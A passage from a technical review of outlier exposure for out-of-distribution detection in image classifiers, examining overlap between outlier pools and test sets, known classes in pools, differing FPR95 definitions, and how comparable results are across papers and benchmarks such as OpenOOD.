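Some pools contain the test classes. ImageNet-RC contains every class of Tiny ImageNet, a common near-outlier test, and an unfiltered ImageNet-21K pool would contain most or all of the classes of SSB-hard. None of the papers discussed here compares the same pool with and without the shared classes, so nobody knows how much this overlap raises the scores. Pools can also contain the known classes. In one experiment, the share of outliers that the detector wrongly accepted doubled when images of known classes made up 30% of the pool.

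### Photographs, classes and sources

Suppose a test set includes photographs of lighthouses. If the pool contains the same photographs, the network may memorise them. If it contains other photographs of lighthouses, the network can learn the class. A pool without lighthouses can still come from the same source as the test set, with the same cropping, compression and resizing. The network can then learn to recognise that processing, whatever the pictures show.

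Researchers have kept the pool and the test outliers from sharing photographs and, more recently, classes. In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues removed individual photographs from their pools. Their later 300K subset also leaves out scenes of the kinds found in Places and LSUN. Zhang and colleagues require that neither the pool nor the validation outliers share classes with the test outliers. *The Best of Both Worlds* forbids shared classes and shared photographs. Neither of these last two papers has a rule about shared sources.

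Such a rule would be hard to follow, since many large collections come from Flickr or a few search engines. It would also exclude some useful tests. In every near group, Zhang and colleagues deliberately include a test set from the same source as the known images, so that a detector has to rely on content. The problem arises when the pool and the test outliers share one source and the known images come from another, because a detector can then separate the outliers from the known images by source alone. This happens when a CIFAR classifier is trained with TIN-597 and tested on Tiny ImageNet, since both sets come from ImageNet-1K and CIFAR does not.

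Figures that Shen and colleagues reprint from an earlier paper suggest that this can matter a great deal. The earlier paper introduced DivOE, another method that trains on outliers. The figures give the FPR95 of a CIFAR-10 classifier, and Shen and colleagues list Tiny ImageNet as the pool:

| Test outliers | No pool | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| iSUN | 56.8% | 0.0% |
| LSUN, resized | 53.6% | 0.0% |
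| LSUN, cropped | 30.6% | 1.0% |
| Textures | 59.3% | 21.8% |
| Places365 | 60.8% | 44.9% |

iSUN, LSUN and Places365 all consist of scenes, while Tiny ImageNet mostly shows objects. Shared classes therefore can't easily explain perfect detection on two of these sets and poor detection on Places365. Similar traces of resizing in the pool and the test pictures are a more likely cause, though the experiment doesn't isolate them. Zhang and colleagues leave the resized copy of LSUN out of their benchmark because its obvious artefacts make detection trivial.

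### Which common pairings overlap?

The table compares pools with sets that researchers use as test outliers. "Possible" means that the documentation does not rule the overlap out.

| Pool | Test outliers | Shared classes | Shared source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 Million Tiny Images without CIFAR's pictures | CIFAR-100 | possible | yes |
| 300K Random Images | Places365, LSUN | removed, according to its makers | possible |
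| ImageNet-RC | Tiny ImageNet | all 200 | yes |
| ImageNet-RC | Places365, Textures | a few | possible |
| TIN-597 | Tiny ImageNet | none | yes |
| Tiny ImageNet, training part | Tiny ImageNet, test part | all | yes |
| ImageNet-800 | SSB-hard | none | yes |
| ImageNet-21K-P, unfiltered | SSB-hard | up to 980 | yes |
| ImageNet-21K, unfiltered | ImageNet-O | most or all | yes |

Training with ImageNet-RC exposes a classifier to every Tiny ImageNet class as an outlier, and perhaps to some of the same photographs. *The Best of Both Worlds* does not test on Tiny ImageNet, so this does not affect its results, but it does test on Places365 and Textures, which overlap slightly with the pool. ImageNet-1K has classes for libraries and greenhouses, which are also scene categories in Places365, and one for honeycombs, a pattern also found in Textures. Strictly speaking, this overlap breaks the paper's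 own rule, but it involves only a small part of each test set.

Zhang and colleagues write that TIN-597 shares no categories with any of their test outliers. But they do not describe a separate check against Places365, so a class such as "library" may remain in TIN-597.

The ImageNet-800 pool needs less filtering because its 800 classes all come from ImageNet-1K, and both near tests were designed to avoid ImageNet-1K classes. These tests are SSB-hard and NINCO, a hand-picked set of 5,879 pictures.

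The clearest class overlap is in SCOOD, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues built to test whether detectors respond to content. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes Tiny ImageNet as both the pool and one of the six sources of test pictures. The pool and that test set contain different photographs of the same classes. The other five sources are less closely related to the pool, so separate results for each would be more informative than the usual average over all six.

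### Pools from the full ImageNet collection

SSB-hard takes its unfamiliar classes from ImageNet-21K-P, according to *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*. An ImageNet-1K classifier that uses all of ImageNet-21K-P as its outlier pool would therefore train on the test's unfamiliar classes.

A detector trained with outliers from ImageNet-21K-P might not see the SSB-hard test photographs themselves. SSB-hard has 49,000 photographs in 980 categories, or exactly 50 per category, and ImageNet-21K-P has 50 validation photographs per category. SSB-hard probably consists of the validation photographs for those 980 categories. If so, a pool made from the training split would contain roughly a million other photographs of the same categories.

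Shen and colleagues used ImageNet-21K-P for their largest experiment. Their description of the datasets does not mention removing ImageNet-1K classes or test-set classes. For their smaller experiment, they do specify that the 800 pool classes differ from the 100 known classes. If they used ImageNet-21K-P unfiltered, about a tenth of the pool would show known classes. The classifier's accuracy does not appear to have suffered. It reached 75.9% after outlier exposure, close to the 76.2% that Zhang and colleagues report for an ordinary network of the same type.

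Besides the average over their four main test sets, Shen and colleagues report separate results for near and far outliers:

| Method | Trained with outliers | Near AUROC | Far AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | no | 81.5% | 94.8% |
| PFS | yes | 80.9% | 85.6% |
| VPC | yes | 82.3% | 87.1% |
| RecOE | yes | 88.5% | 93.6% |

RecOE's advantage is in the near group, where overlap with a pool from ImageNet-21K would be most likely to help. But Shen and colleagues cite another paper's protocol for these tests without naming the datasets, so the overlap is only a possibility. PFS, which also learns from outliers, did slightly worse than Mahalanobis++ on the near group, so shared classes, if there are any, do not guarantee a high score.

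Training a detector once with SSB-hard's 980 categories among the outliers and once without them, using the same number of photographs, would show how much those categories contribute. This would be fairly easy, because the larger version of ImageNet-21K-P would still have more than 9,000 categories after the 980 and the 1,000 known classes were removed.

### Known classes in the pool

A pool that contains known classes trains the classifier to have low confidence on images it should recognise. Lei, Ji and Liu (2025) measured this effect in *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* by mixing CIFAR-10 images into the pool of a CIFAR-10 classifier. They trained the classifier on half of the CIFAR-10 training images and drew the pool's known images from the other half. The rest of the pool came from CIFAR-100, and the pool always contained 50,000 images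 in total.

The table gives averages over six sets of test outliers and five training runs. The detector uses the highest raw class score as its confidence.

| Known images in the pool | AUROC | Accuracy on known classes |
|---|---|---|
| No pool | 89.8% | 91.4% |
| 0% | 96.6% | 92.2% |
| 5% | 95.6% | 91.3% |
| 10% | 95.0% | 90.9% |
| 30% | 92.6% | 89.0% |
| 50% | 90.2% | 88.0% |

If even 5% of the pool consists of images of known classes, the small gain in accuracy from a clean pool disappears. At 50%, detection is barely better than without a pool, and accuracy is more than three points lower. FPR95 is more sensitive, rising from 18.0% with a clean pool to 25.5% with 10% known images and 37.7% with 30%.

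In theory, the damage to detection should be much smaller. If half of the pool is CIFAR-10 images, a typical CIFAR-10 image is half as common in the pool as in the known data. With the usual weight of 0.5, the formula for the ideal classifier gives $p(i|x)=1/(1+0.5\times0.5)=0.8$, and a clear picture of a horse gets a confidence of 0.82. The CIFAR-100 images in the pool still get 0.10, so a threshold between the two would separate them perfectly. Real networks may do worse because they memorise which individual horses belong to the pool, which doesn't help with new horses. The mixed pools also contain fewer true outliers, although the 2018 experiments suggest the number of pool images matters little.

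The experiment is probably close to a worst case, because the added images come from CIFAR-10 itself and so match the known images in style and processing. The many dogs in ImageNet-RC look different from CIFAR-10's, and training with that pool barely lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images in *The Best of Both Worlds*. Accuracy may instead drop on dog images that look more like those in the pool.

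#### Methods that tolerate known images

Lei and colleagues propose a different loss, MVOL, which replaces the uniform target with the network's own probabilities, each capped at a small value. Suppose the cap is 0.1 and the network gives a pool picture of a cat probabilities of 0.98 for cat and 0.01 each for dog and truck. The targets are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.12. The gradient on the cat score is $0.98\times0.12-0.1\approx0.018$, compared with $0.98-0.33\approx0.65$ for outlier exposure. MVOL therefore barely changes a prediction that is already very confident, but it will also be slow to correct the network when it confidently classifies a true outlier as a cat.

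When known images made up half of the pool, MVOL kept an AUROC of 95.2% and an accuracy of 90.8%. WOODS, which Katz-Samuels and colleagues designed for mixed pools, did slightly better, with 95.9% and 91.3%. But the performance of WOODS depended on how the classifier was trained. When Lei and colleagues used WOODS with a network that had been trained to imitate several others, the AUROC was about 85% at every level of mixing, five points lower than without a pool.

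SCOOD assumes a mixed pool because web images often include known classes, and removing them by hand is expensive. In *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ordinary outlier exposure has an AUROC of 88.9% on the CIFAR-10 version of SCOOD, compared with 92.9% for a classifier trained without a pool. The two figures come from separate experiments, but they suggest that an uncleaned pool can be worse than none.

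The paper's own method, which sorts the pool by energy score during training, reaches 97.5%. A pool picture gets a class label if it scores as more familiar than 90% of the labelled images, and counts as an outlier if it scores as less familiar than 70% of them. FPR95 depends on these cut-offs. It was 13.7% in a variant that counted pictures as outliers only if they scored as less familiar than 90% of the labelled images. Lowering that variant's cut-off for a class label to 60% raised FPR95 to 85.3%, presumably because the network then learned to accept many outliers as known classes.

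### Known classes among the test outliers

Test sets have the same fault when some of their supposed outliers show known classes. Before using Tiny ImageNet to test CIFAR classifiers, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 of its 10,000 test pictures, about 12%, because they overlapped with CIFAR. Had these stayed in, even a perfect detector set to accept 95% of known images would have accepted 95% of them too, giving an FPR95 of about 11%. Its AUROC could not have exceeded 94%, because it would do no better than chance at telling the overlapping pictures from CIFAR's own.

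An uncleaned pool can hide this problem. If cats are outliers in both the pool and the test set, a classifier that has learned to give cat images low confidence will score better for rejecting them.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports that test sets of outliers for ImageNet-1K also contain known classes, which were found in each of the existing sets inspected for NINCO. ImageNet-O is especially prone to this because its pictures were selected for being confidently assigned to a known class by a standard network, and some of those assignments may have been correct. Removing such pictures from a test set can change a detector's score even if the detector stays the same.

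For an ImageNet-200 classifier, the same impurity can make the test set overlap with the pool. If the errors are spread evenly across ImageNet-1K's classes, a test picture that shows one of those classes has a four in five chance of showing one of the 800 in the pool. A picture of a pool class would make the test easier for a classifier trained with that pool.

The familiar images can also be mislabelled. Rozumnyi and colleagues examined 2,597 ImageNet-1K validation pictures that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators judged each picture using image searches and AI-written descriptions, and a third joined them when they disagreed. They found that 655 pictures showed something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a type of fish, labelled "electric ray". Another 962 showed a known class, and the annotators could not decide on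 the remaining 980.

The 655 pictures are only 1.3% of the validation set, so they have little effect on most scores. But they are very hard as a test set, and every detector Rozumnyi and colleagues tried accepted at least 51% of them. If ImageNet's training pictures contain similar errors, a pool such as ImageNet-800 includes some classes missing from its list of labels, and a filter based on those labels would not find them.

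## Can results obtained with different pools be compared?

Published scores for outlier exposure are rarely comparable when the pools differ. Using the same pool is not enough to make them comparable, because papers also differ in network, training, test outliers and the definition of FPR95. In the closest thing to a controlled comparison, changing the pool affected detection of near outliers more than changing the training method did, although some methods were large exceptions.

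### One name for many experiments

The table lists AUROC figures that eight papers report for plain outlier exposure. A dash marks a detail left out here.

| Paper | Pool | Training | Test outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2018 | Tiny Images | Wide ResNet, fine-tuned | three artificial sets, four far sets, the other CIFAR dataset | 97.8% | 87.9% |
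| Meinke and colleagues, 2021 | Open Images | – | the other CIFAR dataset only | 91.1% | 77.4% |
| *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2022 | Tiny Images | Wide ResNet, released weights | two kinds of noise, three or four sets of photographs, the other CIFAR dataset | 97.6% | 91.7% |
| *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2022 | Open Images | Wide ResNet, from scratch | nearly the same | 97.3% | 90.4% |
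| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | TIN-597 | ResNet-18, from scratch | near: the other CIFAR dataset, Tiny ImageNet | 94.8% | 88.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | TIN-597 | ResNet-18, from scratch | far: two sets of digits, textures, scenes | 96.0% | 81.4% |
| *The Best of Both Worlds*, 2024 | ImageNet-RC | fine-tuned | six far sets | 98.7% | 95.3% |
| *The Best of Both Worlds*, 2024 | TIN-597 | fine-tuned | six far sets | 97.9% | 93.5% |
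| Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024 | 300K Random Images | – | six far sets | 98.6% | – |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 300K Random Images | Wide ResNet, from scratch | six far sets | 98.6% | 89.8% |
| *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2025 | Tiny ImageNet | – | SCOOD, six sources | 88.9% | – |

The CIFAR-100 column runs from 77.4% to 95.3%, but much of that range comes from differences in the test outliers. The lowest figure is for near outliers alone, and the highest is from a test with no near outliers. Even the two TIN-597 results for far outliers are 12 points apart, because the two papers use different "far" datasets and different training.

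Restricting the comparison to shared test sets helps a little. The 2018 experiments and those of Wang, Vaze and Han both include house numbers, textures and Places365. On these three sets, a CIFAR-10 classifier averages 97.4% with Tiny Images, 98.5% with the 300K subset and 99.4% with YFCC-15M. But the plain classifier averages 89.3% in the 2018 experiments and 92.6% in the later work. Tiny Images therefore gives the largest gain over the plain classifier, at 8.1 points, compared with 5.9 for the 300K subset and 6.8 for YFCC-15M. Neither ranking is quite fair, since a better starting point leaves less room for improvement.

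A single paper can contain several results for the method. In 2018, a Wide ResNet achieved the headline result of 87.9% for CIFAR-100, while a simpler all-convolutional network reached 85.3% with the same pool. A third network, trained alongside an image generator before fine-tuning, reached only 77.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried another confidence score, the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction, which takes every class into account instead of only the most likely one. This lowered their FPR95 for CIFAR-100 from 38.5% to 33.3% without further training.

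The released weights in the table probably belong to the network that Hendrycks and colleagues trained with the pool from the start, rather than the fine-tuned network in the 2018 row. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 95.74%, exactly that of the network trained from the start, while the fine-tuned network was a percentage point less accurate. On near outliers, the released network has an AUROC of 94.8% and the fine-tuned one 93.3%.

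The two papers that use the 300K subset agree on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100. Both test on the same six kinds of far outlier and give results for the highest raw class score. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure raises the average from 78.9% to 90.6% in the experiments of Lei and colleagues, but in those of Wang, Vaze and Han the average barely changes, from 79.8% to 79.6%. If Wang, Vaze and Han used the 300K subset here too, the pool can't explain the disagreement. Training settings are a more likely cause. In Wang, Vaze and Han's CIFAR-10 experiments with the 300K subset, the average was 88.0% with the official outlier exposure settings and 98.6% with their own.

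### Two numbers called FPR95

FPR95 adds a trap of its own, because the 2018 definition and the usual later one measure different mistakes. Let $A_{\text{in}}(t)$ be the share of familiar images whose confidence is above a threshold $t$, and $A_{\text{out}}(t)$ the share of test outliers above it. The two definitions are

$$\text{2018: } 1-A_{\text{in}}(t)\ \text{ where } A_{\text{out}}(t)=0.05, \qquad \text{later: } A_{\text{out}}(t)\ \text{ where } A_{\text{in}}(t)=0.95.$$

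The 2018 number measures false alarms, and the later one measures missed outliers. They come from opposite ends of the same curve, so the 2018 number depends heavily on the outliers that the model classifies most confidently, and the later one on the familiar images it classifies least confidently.

The plain classifiers in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* make the difference visible, because they too come from the 2018 code page. Their AUROC figures agree almost exactly with the 2018 ones, but FPR95 does not:

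| Known classes | Test outliers | AUROC, 2018 | AUROC, 2022 | FPR95, 2018 | FPR95, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.9% | 87.8% | 43.5% | 62.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 91.8% | 91.9% | 28.8% | 48.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4% | 75.3% | 64.9% | 82.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 71.4% | 71.4% | 69.3% | 84.3% |

The change of definition almost certainly explains these gaps of 15 to 20 points, and a reader who missed it could easily draw a false conclusion. With Open Images as the pool, outlier exposure has an FPR95 of 54.1% on CIFAR-100 outliers, which looks worse than the 43.5% of a plain classifier in 2018. But the 54.1% uses the later definition, under which a plain classifier trained in the same way had 60.4%.

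No fixed correction converts an FPR95 between the 2018 definition and the later one. Suppose that 12% of the test outliers show known classes, as in Tiny ImageNet before Zhang and colleagues cleaned it for CIFAR. An otherwise perfect detector would have an FPR95 of about 11% by the later definition. By the 2018 definition, it must flag 95% of the test outliers, including more than half of those that show known classes. It can't tell these from other familiar images, so it would also flag about 58% of the familiar images, giving an FPR95 of about 58%. A conversion needs the whole ROC curve or the individual confidence scores.

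### Does the pool matter more than the method?

To separate the two effects, *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* trains several methods on each of two pools. The methods include outlier exposure, a classifier with a reject class, and a classifier that shares its features with a discriminator. The last two estimate $p(i|x)$, the probability that an image comes from the known data, separately from the class probabilities. The paper combines these estimates into the confidence that an ideal outlier exposure network would give, so the first three rows below use the same kind of score and differ mainly in training. The figures are AUROC, with the other CIFAR dataset as the test outliers.

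| Method | CIFAR-10, Tiny Images | CIFAR-10, Open Images | CIFAR-100, Tiny Images | CIFAR-100, Open Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 94.8% | 90.0% | 79.5% | 76.0% |
| Reject class, combined score | 95.0% | 90.5% | 79.3% | 74.9% |
| Shared discriminator, combined score | 95.1% | 89.8% | 78.5% | 75.5% |
| Reject class, $p(i\|x)$ only | 94.8% | 79.6% | 79.2% | 60.5% |
| Energy training | 93.8% | 76.9% | 77.4% | 71.1% |

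With the pool fixed, the first three methods are within 1.1 points of each other in every column. Changing the pool changes each method's result by 3.0 to 5.4 points. The training recipes for the two pools were not identical, but Meinke and colleagues found gaps of 5.0 and 6.5 points for outlier exposure using the same recipe for both pools, so the pool probably explains most of the difference.

The pool affects results on this test more than the recipe does. For a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with Tiny Images, three sets of experiments give AUROCs of 93.3%, 94.8% and 96.1% on CIFAR-100 outliers. With Open Images, the two available results are 90.0% and 91.1%, both lower than any of the Tiny Images results.

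Neither choice matters much for CIFAR-10 with far outliers, because nearly all scores are close to 100%. The later version of FPR95, averaged over five combinations of known classes and pool, including one based on ImageNet, was 19.5% for outlier exposure, 19.6% for the reject class, 18.4% for the shared discriminator and 60.8% for a plain classifier. No pool-based method was best in all five.

The last two rows of the table are the exceptions. The reject-class rows come from the same trained networks. Ignoring the class probabilities lowers a CIFAR-10 classifier's result by 0.2 points with Tiny Images, but by almost eleven with Open Images. Energy training, whose ideal score also depends only on $p(i|x)$, has a similar weakness. Part of its deficit with Open Images could come from shorter training, because it was fine-tuned for only ten epochs, while the other methods trained with the pool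 for 100. Still, the size of a method's advantage depends on the pool.

Methods that select difficult pictures from the pool can also behave very differently. With Tiny Images as the pool, a CIFAR-100 classifier trained with NTOM has an AUROC of 62.4% on CIFAR-10 outliers, 17 points below outlier exposure and 13 below a plain classifier. Its average FPR95 over all test sets is still the lowest in the comparison, at 32.6%, largely because it detects pictures of classrooms so well. NTOM used a different type of network, so the selection of pictures may not be the only cause. POEM, another method of this kind, went from best to worst when the pool changed from ImageNet-RC to TIN-597.

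For closely related methods, then, the pool matters more on near outliers. This is a problem for papers that claim small improvements. MVOL, Lei and colleagues' method, has an AUROC of 90.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 90.6% for outlier exposure with the same confidence score. Its advantage in FPR95 is larger, 43.0% against 46.2%, but changing the pool can have a larger effect. The comparison is informative only because both methods used the same pool.

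### Did new methods get a fair baseline?

Most of the papers discussed here trained their main baselines on the same pool as the new method. Lei and colleagues re-ran all their baselines using the official code, five times each. Meinke and colleagues retrained older detectors on Open Images. Papadopoulos and colleagues copied the 2018 results, which was reasonable because they used the same pool and tests. Shen and colleagues also reprinted some results from another paper.

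Copying results from earlier papers saves a great deal of computing, but those results may not be reproducible. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* re-ran a detector that compares two estimates of how probable an image is, using its inventors' code and settings. The inventors had reported an AUROC of 93.1% for CIFAR-10 against house numbers. The new run gave 12.6%, so the detector usually ranked the house numbers as more familiar than the CIFAR-10 images. This detector trains on altered CIFAR images instead of an outside pool, so a paper could contain this kind of error, copied from an old table, even if it identified its own pool exactly.

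Re-running a baseline can also put it at a disadvantage. Liu and colleagues designed energy training for fine-tuning a finished classifier, but in their main comparison, Lei and colleagues trained every pool-based method from scratch. Energy training then had an AUROC of 88.4% on CIFAR-100, and its accuracy on the known classes fell to 62.1%, compared with 74.7% for a plain classifier. When Lei and colleagues used the same pool and code but added the pool only for the second half of training, energy training reached an AUROC of 91.0%, which put it slightly ahead of MVOL (90.8%) instead of behind it, and its accuracy recovered to 70.3%.

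### One fixed pool for everyone

Zhang and colleagues compared the datasets used in more than 100 papers from major conferences and found no consistent choice of known classes and test outliers. Their benchmark, OpenOOD, specifies the known classes, the pool, and the validation and test outliers. For CIFAR, they train the same type of network for 100 epochs, three times per method, and use TIN-597 for methods that need a pool.

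On near outliers, outlier exposure has the highest AUROC of the 40 methods in the benchmark, at 94.8% for CIFAR-10 and 88.3% for CIFAR-100. Maximum softmax probability, without a pool, reaches 88.0% and 80.3%. On far outliers, some methods without a pool do better than outlier exposure. LogitNorm, which changes how the network's raw scores enter the loss, reaches 96.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.0% for outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100, G-ODIN reaches 85.7%, compared with 81.4% for outlier exposure.

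These figures are much easier to compare than those in the first table, because the known images, the test outliers and the pool are the same. The protocol also seems reproducible. When Wan and colleagues repeated outlier exposure on the ImageNet-200 version, their AUROC was within 0.4 points of the original on near outliers and within 0.9 on far ones.

Methods that use the same pool can still perform differently. The other three pool-based methods in the benchmark score between 88.7% and 91.0% on near outliers for CIFAR-10, and between 77.1% and 81.0% for CIFAR-100. Outlier exposure beats all three by more than seven points on CIFAR-100, a larger gap than the one between Tiny Images and Open Images. Part of this gap may come from the training recipes, because these methods differ more from one another than the three closely related ones did, and Zhang and colleagues kept each method's official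 settings where possible.

The main objection is that every method is judged on one pool made from ImageNet, TIN-597, which suits some methods better than others. Yang and colleagues designed UDG, one of the three weaker methods, for pools that contain known classes. In their tests with such a pool, it clearly improved on outlier exposure. But TIN-597 was filtered to remove classes related to CIFAR, so it contains few known-class images for UDG to find. In OpenOOD, UDG scores five points below outlier exposure on near outliers for CIFAR-10, and its accuracy on the known classes is two points lower. The benchmark correctly shows that UDG is a poor choice for a clean pool, but it doesn't test UDG on a pool that still contains known classes.

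Using a single pool also makes it hard to tell why a method did poorly. Outlier exposure performs poorly on far outliers for CIFAR-100, which could be due to the method or to the pool, TIN-597. Zhang and colleagues suggest studying pools that are less similar to the test outliers, but their benchmark doesn't allow this because it has only one pool per set of known classes.

Adding a second pool from another source, such as Open Images, would be an improvement and would require fairly few new runs, since only four of the 40 methods train on a pool. Good results with both pools would be much stronger evidence for a method than good results with TIN-597 alone.

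### What a paper needs to report

To reuse a result, other researchers need to know exactly which pictures were in the pool. They need the collection's name, version and split, the number of pictures, any classes or pictures left out, and the resizing method. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* comes close, giving the version of Open Images, the split and the exact number of photographs. But its description of the data gives only the final size, 32 by 32 pixels, and not the resizing method, although the paper warns that a mismatch in resizing can ruin a detector.

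The training details matter just as much: the network, the data augmentation, the weight $\lambda$, the number of pool images per step, and whether the pool was used from the start of training. Public code helps when a paper contains a mistake. For example, Lei and colleagues give the optimiser's momentum as 0.09, a tenth of the usual value and possibly a misprint.

Researchers should report results for a plain classifier trained with the same recipe as the detector, and state which other baselines they re-ran and which they copied. They should also define FPR95 in words and give separate results for each test set, so that later readers can average only the sets that two papers share. Several runs are necessary, especially on CIFAR-100, where the FPR95 of outlier exposure had a standard deviation of 3.7 points over five runs by Lei and colleagues. If the pool is new, an extra result with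 TIN-597 or another common pool would help readers compare the paper with earlier work.

Releasing the trained weights is better still. Released weights allowed other researchers to test the 2018 networks four years later on new outliers and with the other definition of FPR95. Where that isn't possible, researchers could publish a small file with the confidence score of every test image. Anyone could then compute either version of FPR95, or remove mislabelled pictures from a test set and score the detector again.
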